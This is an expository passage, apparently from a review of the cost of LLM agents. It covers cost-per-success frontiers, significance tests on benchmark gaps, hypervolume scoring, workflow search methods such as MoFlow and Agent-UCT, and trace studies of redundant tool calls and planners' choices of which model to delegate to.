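The frontier consists of GPT-6 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Astra solved as many tasks as Sonnet but cost twice as much, so Sonnet dominates it. The costs exclude grading and infrastructure.

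Sonnet's successes cost about $3.60 each on average and those of Opus 5.5 about $8.20, but neither average is the right number for choosing between them. Opus 5.5 solved five more tasks and cost $217.74 more:

($353.89 − $136.15) / (43 − 38) ≈ $44 for each extra success.

By the break-even rule from the previous section, a hospital should choose Opus 5.5 for the whole set only if it values a success at more than $44. Moving from GPT-6 Sol to Sonnet costs only $2.36 per extra success, which is less than GPT-6 Sol's average cost per success. A buyer who can leave some tasks undone could therefore match GPT-6 Sol's 31 successes, on average, for about $111 by giving Sonnet a random 82% of the tasks.

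More than four fifths of the extra money went on reading MRI scans and selecting tumour slides, with no net gain in tasks solved. Opus 5.5 solved one more MRI task than Sonnet and one fewer slide task. On auditing records, it solved three more tasks for an extra $13. If Opus 5.5 had handled only record audits, clinical calculations and survival predictions, and Sonnet everything else, the same attempts would have produced 43 successes for about $149. This split relies on hindsight, and each of these categories has only five to eight tasks, so a real planner should expect to do worse. Still, the result suggests how much choosing the right model for each task might save.

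The five-task lead itself is uncertain. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks that one solved and the other failed can separate them. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss. The chance that five tosses all favour the same agent is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%,

which is above the usual 5% threshold. With six it is 3.1%. Srinivasan and Menzies conclude that a benchmark with n tasks needs a gap of at least 6/n for this test to detect a difference. A lead of five tasks is therefore never enough, however large the benchmark.

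The evidence here is even weaker. Because Sonnet solved more of the slide tasks, it must have solved at least one that Opus 5.5 failed. Among the tasks that only one of the two models solved, the best possible split for Opus 5.5 is six to one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time.

This does not mean the two agents are equally good. The extra $218 would work out to about $22 per extra success if the true gap were ten tasks, but it would be wasted if there were no gap. A larger benchmark would narrow the range. Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that the 307 problems in USACO are enough to detect a true gap of 6.6 percentage points four times out of five, and the gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet is about that size.

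The same problem affects the top of the best-known coding leaderboard, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) compared the top ten systems in pairs, giving each software project equal weight. In 39 of the 45 pairs, the difference was either too uncertain to pick a winner or smaller than two percentage points.

### How the budget changes the ranking

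These comparisons also depend on how many tokens each system is allowed to use. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models under seven limits on answer length, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On school mathematics with a limit of 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS had the highest score of the four, 94.9%. On graduate-level science questions, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, led at 512 tokens and Llama 3.3 70B led at 1,024.

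Some of these reversals reflect cut-off answers. A model scores zero on a question if its working reaches the token limit before it gives an answer. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, this happened to Qwen-3 32B on 60% of the science questions. On competition mathematics at that limit, GPT-OSS led overall, but Qwen led on the questions that all four models finished. GPT-OSS is still the better choice for that task under that limit, but its lead is not evidence of better reasoning.

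Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that models lost some correct answers when the token limit rose, which they attribute to overthinking. But the limit only cuts text off, so a model that finishes within 1,024 tokens should write the same answer when allowed 4,096. The losses may instead come from ordinary variation between runs. This variation occurs even at the setting meant to prevent it, which is why plain retries helped on HumanEval.

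The study covers single answers rather than agents, but agent benchmarks also have spending limits. SWE-Agent, a coding agent, was limited to $4 per attempt. Such a limit could make a slow, thorough agent lose a comparison it would otherwise win. However, extra reasoning does not always help. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

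Penalising spending can change the ranking, just as limiting it can. Huang applied the additive penalty to four systems on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest until λ reached 0.0514 per dollar, when o4-mini overtook it. Sonnet was therefore the better choice only if a success was worth more than about $19.50 (1/0.0514). The switching point is uncertain because no two of the four systems clearly differed in success rate.

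Huang also reports that the four systems scored 18 to 20 points higher when given four attempts at each task, with any success counting, than when given one. A buyer can get that benefit only by paying for the extra attempts and having a way to recognise the successful one.

### Hypervolume and its hidden exchange rate

Some evaluators combine success and cost in a single score. *The Cost of Knowing* (2026) compares a strategy that generates four answers and keeps the best with a cheaper agent. The four-answer strategy scored higher for factual accuracy, 0.9169 against 0.9103, but used nearly four times as many tokens. Once the score included cost, the cheaper agent led by 0.5217 to 0.5169. With a small enough weight on cost, the four-answer strategy would still lead.

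Hypervolume is a way to score a whole frontier. With two measures it is simply an area. The evaluator chooses a reference point, such as no successes for $400, and measures the area between that point and the frontier. For the three frontier systems in *HealthAgentBench*, this is

31 × (136.15 − 119.65) + 38 × (353.89 − 136.15) + 43 × (400 − 353.89) ≈ 10,768.

Each term is the highest number of successes achievable within a range of budgets, multiplied by the width of that range. Dividing the total by 400 gives 26.9, the average number of successes a buyer would get from the best affordable system if every budget from $0 to $400 were equally likely.

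This area is useful for comparing two sets of systems, such as those found by two methods that search for agent designs. It has no explicit λ, but it still implies an exchange rate between successes and dollars. If Opus 5.5 solved one more task, the area would grow by 46.11, the distance from its cost to the $400 limit. If it cost a dollar less, the area would grow by 5, its lead over Sonnet in tasks solved. One success is therefore worth 46.11/5, or about $9. If the evaluator raised the limit to $1,000, it would be worth about $129.

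The limit also affects how much each system appears to contribute. With a limit of $400, removing GPT-6 Sol from the frontier reduces the area more than twice as much as removing Opus 5.5. With a limit of $1,000, removing Opus 5.5 reduces it six times as much as removing GPT-6 Sol. Plotting cost on a logarithmic scale also changes the weights, because budgets between $1 and $10 then count as much as those between $10 and $100. Hypervolumes are comparable only if the evaluators used the same limit, scale and price list.

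### How quickly a frontier ages

A measured frontier soon goes out of date, because the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. The rate depends heavily on what researchers measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold a year on another. It also cites a study in which token prices at a fixed level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year.

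Recent models show the same trend on broader tests. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an index and calculates the average cost per task. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 60 points at $3.25 per task. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at about a third of that cost (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost*, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had tied with the newer Fable 5.1 at about 40% of its cost per task. At the cheap end of the frontier, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 points at about 3 cents per task. A chart on Simon Willison's weblog shows models with similar or lower scores costing ten times as much.

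A newly released model may not be on the frontier of intelligence and cost. *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) covers three models that OpenAI offered together, each with several reasoning settings. For every setting of Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna was better on either intelligence or cost and no worse on the other.

Token prices predict these changes poorly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) notes that Astra's token prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still cost less than Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, mainly because it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the comparison.

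If all prices fell by the same proportion, the same systems would stay on the frontier, but the best choice could shift to a more accurate one, provided the value of a success stayed the same. After a tenfold fall, the five extra successes in *HealthAgentBench* would cost about $4.40 each instead of $44, so a buyer who values a success at $10 would switch from Sonnet to Opus 5.5.

### Why one system costs more than another

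Benchmark totals rarely show why one system costs more than another. On the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* recorded costs of $171 for GPT-5 in one harness and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in another, with accuracies only two percentage points apart. Because both the model and the harness differed, the gap in cost cannot be attributed to either one alone. Testing every model in both harnesses helps, but here it did not show that one harness was better overall, because Claude models did better in one and OpenAI models in the other. Huang likewise warns that public leaderboard records do not identify the causal effect of a harness or a task.

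*HealthAgentBench* has the same limitation. On the ten MRI tasks, Opus 5.5 cost $14.57 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra $2.43, and each solved two. Opus 5.5 has lower token prices, so it probably used many more tokens. It also took more than four times as long. It may have examined more images, re-read a longer history or repeated work, but the totals don't show which.

Agents can also cost more because they persist on difficult tasks. In the software repairs that Srinivasan and Menzies analysed, attempts averaged $4.38 on tasks that fewer than 30% of runs solved, compared with $2.59 on tasks of medium difficulty. Some of the extra spending may have been necessary and some useless, and separating the two requires a record of individual calls.

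## Search experiments: finding cheaper workflow designs

Search experiments keep the models' weights fixed and vary the workflow on the same questions. A workflow specifies the roles, the model that fills each role, and the steps and their order. A search program proposes a workflow, runs it on sample questions, records the results and uses them to choose the next workflow to try.

AFlow, the usual baseline, has a language model revise a whole workflow at a time and records one accuracy score for each version. It returns a single workflow, so anyone who wants a cheaper one has to run the search again.

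### One search for many preferences

*MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) keeps several scores instead: accuracy, cost in tokens, latency (the number of model calls made one after another), consistency over three repeated runs, and robustness to three rewordings of each question. Consistency and robustness each equal 1 − 4 × the variance in accuracy, so each is 1 when the outcome never changes.

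Each trial starts with an empty workflow and a random set of weights on the five objectives. A language model proposes up to four edits, such as adding a step that writes code, repeating a step in a loop, running parallel attempts, or stopping. The program picks the edit with the best record under similar weights, with a bonus for edits it has rarely tried. The language model then fills in the details, and the process repeats. When the workflow is complete, the program runs it on 10 to 20 sample questions. It stores the five resulting numbers at every decision that led there, and each decision keeps all the results that no other result dominates. (If a trial ends at an unfinished workflow, a small neural network predicts the scores that only a complete run could measure.)

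A user can later supply any weights, and the program walks down the tree, choosing at each decision the edit with the best stored result for those weights. This requires no further model calls. On SWE-Bench, one search produced workflows ranging from a single repair step, which used 25,000 tokens per problem, to a four-step design with voting and repeated repairs, which used 194,000.

Lu and colleagues compared MoFlow with six other search methods on six benchmarks in mathematics, code and question answering. They reran each baseline for each of eleven sets of weights, but ran MoFlow's search only once, without giving it the weights. MoFlow's average hypervolume was 24.0, against 21.7 for the best baseline. A second version, which predicts results from the records of earlier searches instead of running workflows, reached 24.4. The better of the two versions led on four benchmarks and trailed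 by less than 1% on the other two.

This score is not very sensitive to token use on the benchmarks that need fewer tokens, because its reference point is 300,000 tokens per problem. On MATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems, MoFlow's workflows averaged 5,700 tokens. Doubling that would shrink the volume of a single workflow by only about 2%.

Plotting accuracy against tokens is a more direct test. MoFlow matched or extended the combined frontier of all six baselines on five benchmarks. On MATH-Hard, the most accurate baseline workflow was still more accurate than any MoFlow found, but it cost roughly ten times as much. A buyer might still prefer that workflow if mistakes are expensive.

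MoFlow ranks workflows by a weighted sum, so it can miss frontier points such as system B in the earlier example. This limitation cannot explain the MATH-Hard result, because the most accurate workflow always ranks first when accuracy has all the weight. Either the search never built such a workflow, or its higher accuracy did not show up on the 20 sample questions. The test sets were also small, with 50 questions or fewer.

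### Charging for the search itself

A MoFlow search that runs its workflows used 116 to 597 million tokens per benchmark. A baseline search for a single set of weights used 5.6 to 28.7 million, so someone who already knows the weights would use far fewer tokens with a baseline search.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-UCT*, include the price of testing in the search. A standard rule called UCT picks the branch with the highest average quality plus a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Agent-UCT subtracts a third term:

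score of a branch = average quality + exploration bonus − γ × predicted cost of the next complete evaluation.

The program saves the output of every step, so testing one workflow makes it cheaper to test others that begin with the same steps. The cost term affects only which branch the program tests next. The program chooses the final workflow on quality alone, so the method saves money on searching but does not favour workflows that are cheap to run.

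On HotpotQA, Agent-UCT reached an F1 score of 69.57%, compared with 68.01% for plain UCT, averaged over five runs. Both had a budget of 32 million tokens, weighted by model size, which was enough for complete evaluations of about 18 of the 61,344 possible workflows. Both methods tested about the same number, so the gain came from which workflows they tested. But choosing branches at random scored 68.80%, which suggests that plain UCT was a weak baseline here. Checking the finalists on separate questions raised the total to about 59 million tokens.

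On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Agent-UCT scored 93.07% at the smallest budget, against 92.60% for UCT and 91.60% for AFlow. At the largest budget, AFlow did as well as Agent-UCT. Cost-aware search may therefore help most when the budget allows only a few tests.

### Choosing a model for each role

*Which Model for Which Role?* keeps the roles and their order fixed and varies only the models. Ten models and two roles give 100 possible assignments of models to roles, and the largest of the paper's eight benchmarks has 1,681 assignments. Testing every assignment on every question would cost between $2.55 and $2,067, depending on the benchmark.

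An assignment that is expensive to use is also expensive to test. The CC-Gittins method first tests every assignment on four questions. Two controllers, one searching for high quality and the other for low cost, then take turns choosing the next test and share all results. Each compares what further testing might reveal with its weighted cost. If no test is worth its cost, the controller halves the weight on cost and continues. The quality controller therefore tends to test good-value assignments first, then better but more expensive ones.

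After each batch of up to four questions, the program recommends every assignment that no other dominates. It uses cautious estimates for this, lowering each estimated quality and raising each estimated cost by one standard deviation. The user can stop at any point.

On BIRD Dev, a benchmark of database questions, the method found an average of 89% of the frontier at a tenth of the $947 that full testing would cost, and it recommended no dominated assignments. On HotpotQA, it found 58% of the frontier at a tenth of the full cost and 74% at three tenths, and nearly everything it recommended was on the frontier. These figures come from replaying recorded runs.

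### Rewriting the planner's instructions

A search can also change a planner's instructions. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the planner can only finish or create a worker by specifying an instruction, the relevant context, a set of tools and a model. To improve its choices, Ruan and colleagues ran it on tasks and gave the trajectories, with their success and cost, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which edited the planner's instructions. They did this for five rounds of six trajectories, starting each round from the instructions with the best results so far.

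On the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, success rose from 72.12% to 75.15% and average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The gain in success is five tasks, too few to establish an improvement by the test in the previous section.

The comparison with using a single worker model is less favourable. With only Gemini 3 Flash as the worker, the same system succeeded on 80.00% of tasks at $0.79 per task. With only DeepSeek-V3.2, it succeeded on 67.87% at $0.14. Sending a random 66% of tasks to the Gemini version and the rest to the DeepSeek version would also cost $0.57 per task, with an expected success rate of 75.9%. The rewritten instructions improved the planner's choice of models, but the result was no better than this random split.

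### When a search pays for itself

If the new design succeeds as often as the old one,

tasks needed to break even = cost of the search / saving per task.

In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) measured both the cost of creating a workflow and the saving on each run. They had a language model read records of successful attempts at a recurring task and write a fixed workflow for it, mostly in ordinary code. For removing old songs from a music library, collecting the records and writing the workflow cost $0.126. The agent cost $0.0041 per run and the workflow made no model calls, so the workflow paid for itself after 31 runs. Workflows for two other kinds of task needed 41 and 50 runs. The study had only 24 to 27 different instances of each kind of task, so none of the workflows would have paid for itself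 if each instance had come up once.

AOrchestra's 30 trajectories cost $0.70 each, or $21 in total. The rewriting saves 13 cents per task, so it would take about 160 tasks to recover the $21, and more to recover the cost of the calls to Claude.

Searches that test many designs take longer. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) ran AFlow searches that each tested 20 workflows on 20 puzzles, at an average of $0.0064 per run. That makes $2.56 per search, before the cost of proposing the workflows. If the winner cost half the average, it would save $0.0032 per task and pay for the search after 800 tasks. In general, testing n designs on m questions takes

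n × m / s

tasks to repay, where s is the saving as a share of the average cost of a test run. The price of a run cancels out, so a uniform fall in prices does not make a search pay off sooner.

MoFlow's search on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, used 132 million tokens and produced workflows that averaged 5,600 tokens per problem. Even if these workflows replaced a design that used ten times as many tokens, it would take about 2,600 problems to save as many tokens as the search used, and the benchmark has 30. The version that predicts results needs only about 3 million tokens per search, but it learned from 801 workflows that earlier searches had already used tokens to run.

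Workflow search can be made cheaper. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, found that AFlow's results levelled off early while its token use kept growing. After a few full tests, they had the language model predict each workflow's score and checked the prediction on 1% to 3% of the questions. This cut token use by up to 83% and lowered performance by 0.61% on average. The method in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) builds a workflow in one pass from earlier designs, for less than a cent per benchmark.

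Some searches produce a better design that costs more to run. Workflows from *FlowScout* (2026) were more reliable than a simple agent but took 22.8 seconds per query instead of 11.4. Such a search can recover its own cost only if the extra successes are worth more than the added running cost.

### Overfitting to the search questions

A search picks the design with the best measured score, and some of that score is luck. Suppose 20 designs all have a true success rate of 70%, and each attempts 20 questions. If their mistakes are independent, the highest score will be about 88% on average. Wang and colleagues found little difference between AFlow's five best workflows on new questions, which suggests that choosing among them was largely a matter of chance.

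Lu and colleagues measured overfitting by dividing hypervolume on new questions by hypervolume on the search questions. The ratio was between 0.66 and 0.93 on five benchmarks. On the sixth it was 1.95 because the search questions happened to be harder, which shows that the ratio is unreliable with so few questions. Building a separate workflow for each question overfitted more, with ratios as low as 0.28 on rewordings of the same question. It also took a lot of compute, about 5.6 million search tokens per AIME problem.

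*Which Model for Which Role?* tested its recommendations on new questions from two benchmarks. On the benchmark for matching restaurant records, 52% of the recommended assignments were dominated, but they were close to the frontier, and the recommended set kept 99.9% of its hypervolume.

Workflows compiled from more varied examples solve more tasks. When García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled a workflow from a single successful attempt, it solved 4 of 10 new alarm-setting tasks and 2 of 10 song tasks, because it treated details of that one request as fixed. When compiled from three attempts, it solved all 10 of each. Every wording in the test had also appeared in the full set of examples, so the result does not show how the workflows would handle a new kind of request.

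### When prices or models change

When prices change, developers can use recorded token counts to update costs, but only for the designs they tested. If their search skipped an expensive model and its price later falls by 80%, they will have little information about that model.

A new model requires new tests. With two roles, adding an eleventh model to the original ten creates 21 new assignments. Old designs can still be useful starting points. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) moved designs optimised for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 without changes, and performance improved on both. Optimising the designs further for each new model improved performance more. The best search method can also differ between models. On AIME, SkillFlow had the highest hypervolume of all the methods with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the lowest with Gemini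 3 Flash.

### Finding the cause of a cost

Unlike a leaderboard of finished products, search experiments can change one part of a system and hold the rest constant. García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the small model that made decisions in their compiled workflows with a larger one, which raised the cost sevenfold without changing success. Replacing the whole workflow with the original agent raised the cost 139-fold. The agent read about 90,000 input tokens per run, while the workflow read 452, so most of the saving came from not re-reading the context.

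A fixed design cannot adjust its spending during a task as new needs arise. Suppose a search finds that the best design for the bakery's question uses one worker to total the invoices and another to check the totals. The workflow runs the check even when the first worker's figures are clearly correct. If the March invoices turn out to be in another folder, it has no step for finding them. A design can include conditions, such as calling a stronger model when a test fails, but someone has to think of them in advance. A planner such as AOrchestra's can read the first worker's report and then decide whether to call a second.

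## Trace studies: where agents spend without need

An agent that plans as it goes can respond to what it finds, but it can also repeat a search, check a fact twice or call a stronger model than the step needs. Trajectories record these choices, so researchers can look for the calls that made an attempt expensive.

### Token use in coding agents

Bai and colleagues recorded eight models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. A repair used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single coding question and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Most of the tokens used in repairs were input tokens from re-reading the history. In Sonnet 4.5's trajectories, re-reading cached text was the largest expense in every phase of the work.

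That is not true of every model. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five tasks from the same benchmark. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because 96.3% of the input came from the cache at a low price. Trimming the context would have saved little in these runs, whereas taking fewer steps saves both input and output.

Costs also vary between runs of the same task. In Bai and colleagues' data, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Smékal's repeated runs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 around their average. With that much variation, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the typical ratio in Bai and colleagues' data.

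Some of the spending looks avoidable. The more expensive runs viewed and edited the same files more often. On the 230 problems that all eight models solved, Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 took fewer file actions than the others, while about half of the file actions by Kimi-K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder were repeats. A weaker model may need to look at a file again, but the comparison at least shows that these problems can be solved with fewer file actions.

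Every model failed on another 100 problems. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used under 500,000 more tokens on these than on the problems that every model solved, but Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably detect when a task is hopeless and stop.

Users can also cause unnecessary spending by leaving out information that the agent then has to work out. When Smékal cut a full task description down to a short user story, the average cost rose by 29.7%, with increases ranging from 13% to 115% across the five tasks. The success rate showed no clear change.

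Agents are poor at predicting how many tokens they will use. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code, then asked it to estimate its token use before starting the repair. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and the models consistently underestimated. Two of the older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the repair. Human experts' difficulty ratings were also a weak guide to token use. Of the repairs they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair they expected to take over an hour.

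Measuring a task's cost works better than asking for an estimate. Smékal used four tasks to learn how cost changes with the task description and the amount of reasoning, then made one 11-cent trial run on a fifth. This predicted the fifth task's cost under other settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. But the trial is an attempt at the task, so it mostly helps someone who expects to run the task again.

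### Calls that an agent could have left out

File counts can't show whether a particular call was needed. To find unneeded calls, Ye and colleagues examined 221 trajectories on the GAIA benchmark from two sizes of Qwen3.5, a model family released in February 2026. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged each trajectory call by call. It marked a call as removable if the agent could have dropped it, or merged it with a neighbouring call, without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

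The judge found at least one removable call in 183 trajectories, or 82.8%. These had 5.7 removable calls on average, and 68.0% of all calls were removable. The 9-billion-parameter model made removable calls in 85.7% of its trajectories and the 27-billion-parameter model in 80.2%. Ye and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the training objective causes the waste more than any one model's lack of skill does. The evidence for this is weak, because the two models come from one family and may waste calls for other shared reasons.

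They sorted the waste into three forms, and a trajectory can contain more than one.

| Form of waste | What the agent does | Share of the 183 trajectories | Wrong answers in those trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | Searches aimlessly, confirms a fact again or splits one lookup into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated call | Makes nearly the same call and gets nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
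| Evidence gap | Sees a useful lead, ignores it and searches elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

One trajectory of the smaller model shows all three. Six of its searches returned a link to a World Bank table with yearly figures for each country, but the agent never opened it. Only five of its calls advanced the task, and it reached the limit of 20 without answering.

The rarer forms of unnecessary spending are associated with more wrong answers but may not cause them, because a hard question can make an agent both repeat itself and fail.

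Trajectories that reach the call limit account for a large share of calls. When Ye and colleagues ran the smaller model three times on GAIA's 165 validation questions, 15.6% of its trajectories hit the limit. Nearly all of these ended in a wrong answer, and together they made up 38% of all calls. Many ended in a loop of near-identical calls, so software that detected the loop could have stopped them early at little risk.

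The reliability of the 68% figure depends on the judge. Ye and colleagues tested the judge on 7,964 calls from the smaller model and from a trained version of it run at low and high effort settings. They used a simple rule to find 1,307 calls that used the same tool as an earlier call, with nearly the same request and result. The judge had marked 99.8% of these as removable. However, these are the easiest cases and make up only 16% of the calls. The comparison does not test the judge's opinion that a search was aimless or that a second check was unnecessary. The trained version's results give the figure better support. At the low effort setting, it made 59% fewer calls on GAIA than the original model and succeeded almost as often (39.8% against 40.2%).

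### Tools for arithmetic that models can do unaided

A call can be unnecessary even if it returns something new, because the model might have got the answer right without it. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 16 models, from Llama 3.1 (2024) to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025), on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K's test set. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools. A question counted as easy for a model if it got the answer right at least half the time. The models then answered again with the option to run code in a Python interpreter.

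| Models | Calls per easy question | Change in accuracy, easy questions | Change in accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models | 0.53 | −6.8 points | +29.6 points |
| Four models trained to use the interpreter | 1.42 | −3.3 points | +10.8 points |
| Six general open models | 0.86 | −14.5 points | +1.5 points |

The three groups averaged 0.93 calls per easy question, and each made only 0.05 to 0.15 more calls per hard question. Two small Llama models account for most of the loss in the last group, and its four Qwen models lost 2.5 points on average.

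Two models gained on easy questions. SimpleTIR-7B rose by 7.1 points even though it made 1.2 calls per easy question, so frequent calling does not always do harm. Its training discarded attempts that contained empty turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by 1.9 points, but this result is hard to interpret because only 360 of the 1,319 problems counted as easy for it without tools, compared with 1,092 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The test set-up may have been at fault, for example if the grader rejected the format of Haiku's answers.

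The way the easy questions were chosen exaggerates the loss, but combining them with the hard questions removes this bias. Across the whole test, 14 of the 16 models still did worse with the interpreter, with the same two exceptions. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 95.3% to 91.5%.

The calls themselves probably did not cause all of the loss. GLM-4.6 made 0.09 calls per easy question and lost 5 points, so more than half of the calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one to explain the whole loss. The added instructions about the tool, or a change in how the model wrote its answers, may have caused some of it.

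Zeng and colleagues then asked whether models call tools less when they know more. They had each model answer each question 1,024 times without tools, using questions from GSM8K and two years of a harder mathematics competition. They used the share of correct answers to measure the model's knowledge, sorted the questions by this share, and counted the calls the model made when it had the interpreter.

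Under the break-even rule, a model should make most of its calls where they raise its chance of success most. For Qwen3-8B, the largest gains came on questions that it answered correctly 20% to 40% of the time unaided. Yet it averaged 2.2 calls on questions where its unaided accuracy was above 90% and calls tended to lower it, and it often made none where its unaided accuracy was below 20%. Across models, the number of calls did not fall consistently as unaided accuracy rose. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models estimate their own knowledge inaccurately.

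The pattern is more reliable than the number of calls, since the same Qwen3-8B made only 0.56 calls per easy question in the test of easy and hard questions. The tool in all of these results was also a Python interpreter. The balance may differ for a search engine, which can supply facts that a model cannot work out.

In a separate test, all the available tools were irrelevant to the question, so the right response was to make no call. Leading models still made a call in 19.8% of cases and open models in 37.5%.

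### Which workers an untrained planner chooses

A planner's choice of worker often affects the bill more than the number of calls does. The planner overpays when it picks an expensive model although a cheaper one would have done equally well. Researchers have tested this with planners that were given instructions but no training in delegation.

*ToolOrchestra* tests GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B as planners on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic problems. Each planner could call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two open Qwen models, and was told to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B sent 73% of its work to GPT-5. GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time, mostly GPT-5-mini.

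The paper describes a bias towards models from the planner's own family and a bias towards the strongest model regardless of cost. The appendix swaps the names that the main text gives these biases. GPT-5's choices don't show which bias was responsible, because the models from its own family were also the strongest available. GPT-5 might even have preferred GPT-5-mini to itself because of the instruction about cost.

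If so, it was a bad saving. In the main experiment, the planners could choose from a longer list of models and could also use web search and a code interpreter.

| GPT-5 as planner with | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 23.4% | 66.3% | 6.2 cents |
| Search and code | 35.1% | 74.0% | 30.2 cents |
| Search, code and other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 17.8 cents |

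FRAMES is a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the cost is an average over the two benchmarks. Adding the other models lowered the cost, but GPT-5 then did worse than it had with no tools and cost nearly three times as much. *ToolOrchestra* attributes this to GPT-5's tendency to default to GPT-5-mini, which it called 5.6 times per task on average, against 2.7 calls to GPT-5. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5-mini's answers misled the planner or the planner did less of the work it was good at. In either case, the planner delegated to a model that was too weak, which is the opposite of overpayment.

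Qwen3-8B gained from relying on GPT-5. It scored 4.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with only search and code and 30.6% with the other models, while its cost rose from 1.3 to 27.6 cents. A strong preference for one expensive worker therefore doesn't prove overpayment, because a cheaper worker would often have failed on questions this hard.

Qian and colleagues found a similar preference when models could delegate mathematics and coding problems to any of a dozen others. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B sent over 75% of their delegated calls to GPT-5. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 usually answered the question themselves, although they were told to delegate when unsure.

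A planner that never delegates can still be expensive. On a set of Olympiad problems, GPT-5 as planner was right 84% of the time at 2.9 cents per question, and GPT-5-mini was right 83% of the time at 0.5 cents. Each additional correct answer from GPT-5 therefore cost about $2.36. Even with help from stronger models, Qwen3-8B was right only 73% of the time and cost slightly more than GPT-5-mini.

These planners all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may delegate better, particularly those that their developers have trained to manage other agents.

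### Finding the cheapest plan when prices are known

In these tests the planner had to guess how well each worker would do. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) removed that uncertainty. Its agents plan parts of a trip, such as choosing a restaurant, in a fixed series of steps. Each step has its own tool, priced between 15 and 25 units. Other tools perform several consecutive steps and cost slightly more or less than the separate tools combined. The agent sees all the prices and has to reach the goal as cheaply as possible.

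With five steps, there are four points where one tool can hand over to the next, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide the work. The benchmark excludes the single tool that does everything, which leaves 15. With eight steps, the same count gives 127. A short program can compare them all instantly.

Ten models from 2024 and 2025 had much more trouble. On five-step tasks, GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence 95.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.7%. The other eight were all below 60%. GPT-4o scored 13.7%, little better than the 10.8% of a simple rule that picks the tool with the lowest average price at each step. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5 fell below 75%. Models that wrote out more of the possible plans before choosing tended to do better.

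The test counts a plan as a failure even if it costs only one unit too much, so the size of the overspending shows more clearly what went wrong. Leaving out the attempts with repeated or extra calls reduced the average excess cost by 81% for GPT-4o and by 91% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which means redundant calls added more to the excess than choosing the wrong plan did.

Agents coped badly when prices changed during a task without an announcement. GPT-5 found the cheapest plan around 20 percentage points less often, and its success rate in the hardest version of this test was 34.9%. To adapt, an agent has to notice that the price has changed, then work out the cheapest way to finish from where it is.

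### When a useless call was a reasonable bet

In most real work, an agent can't know before it acts whether a call will be wasteful, as it can in *CostBench*. Suppose the bakery's planner has found all the invoices for 2025 but suspects that the electricity company later corrected one of them. Another search costs 5 cents and has a 20% chance of finding a correction that changes the answer. If a correct answer is worth $2, the search is worth 40 cents on average, so the planner should make it. But four times out of five the search will find no such correction, and a judge reading the finished trajectory will probably mark it as removable.

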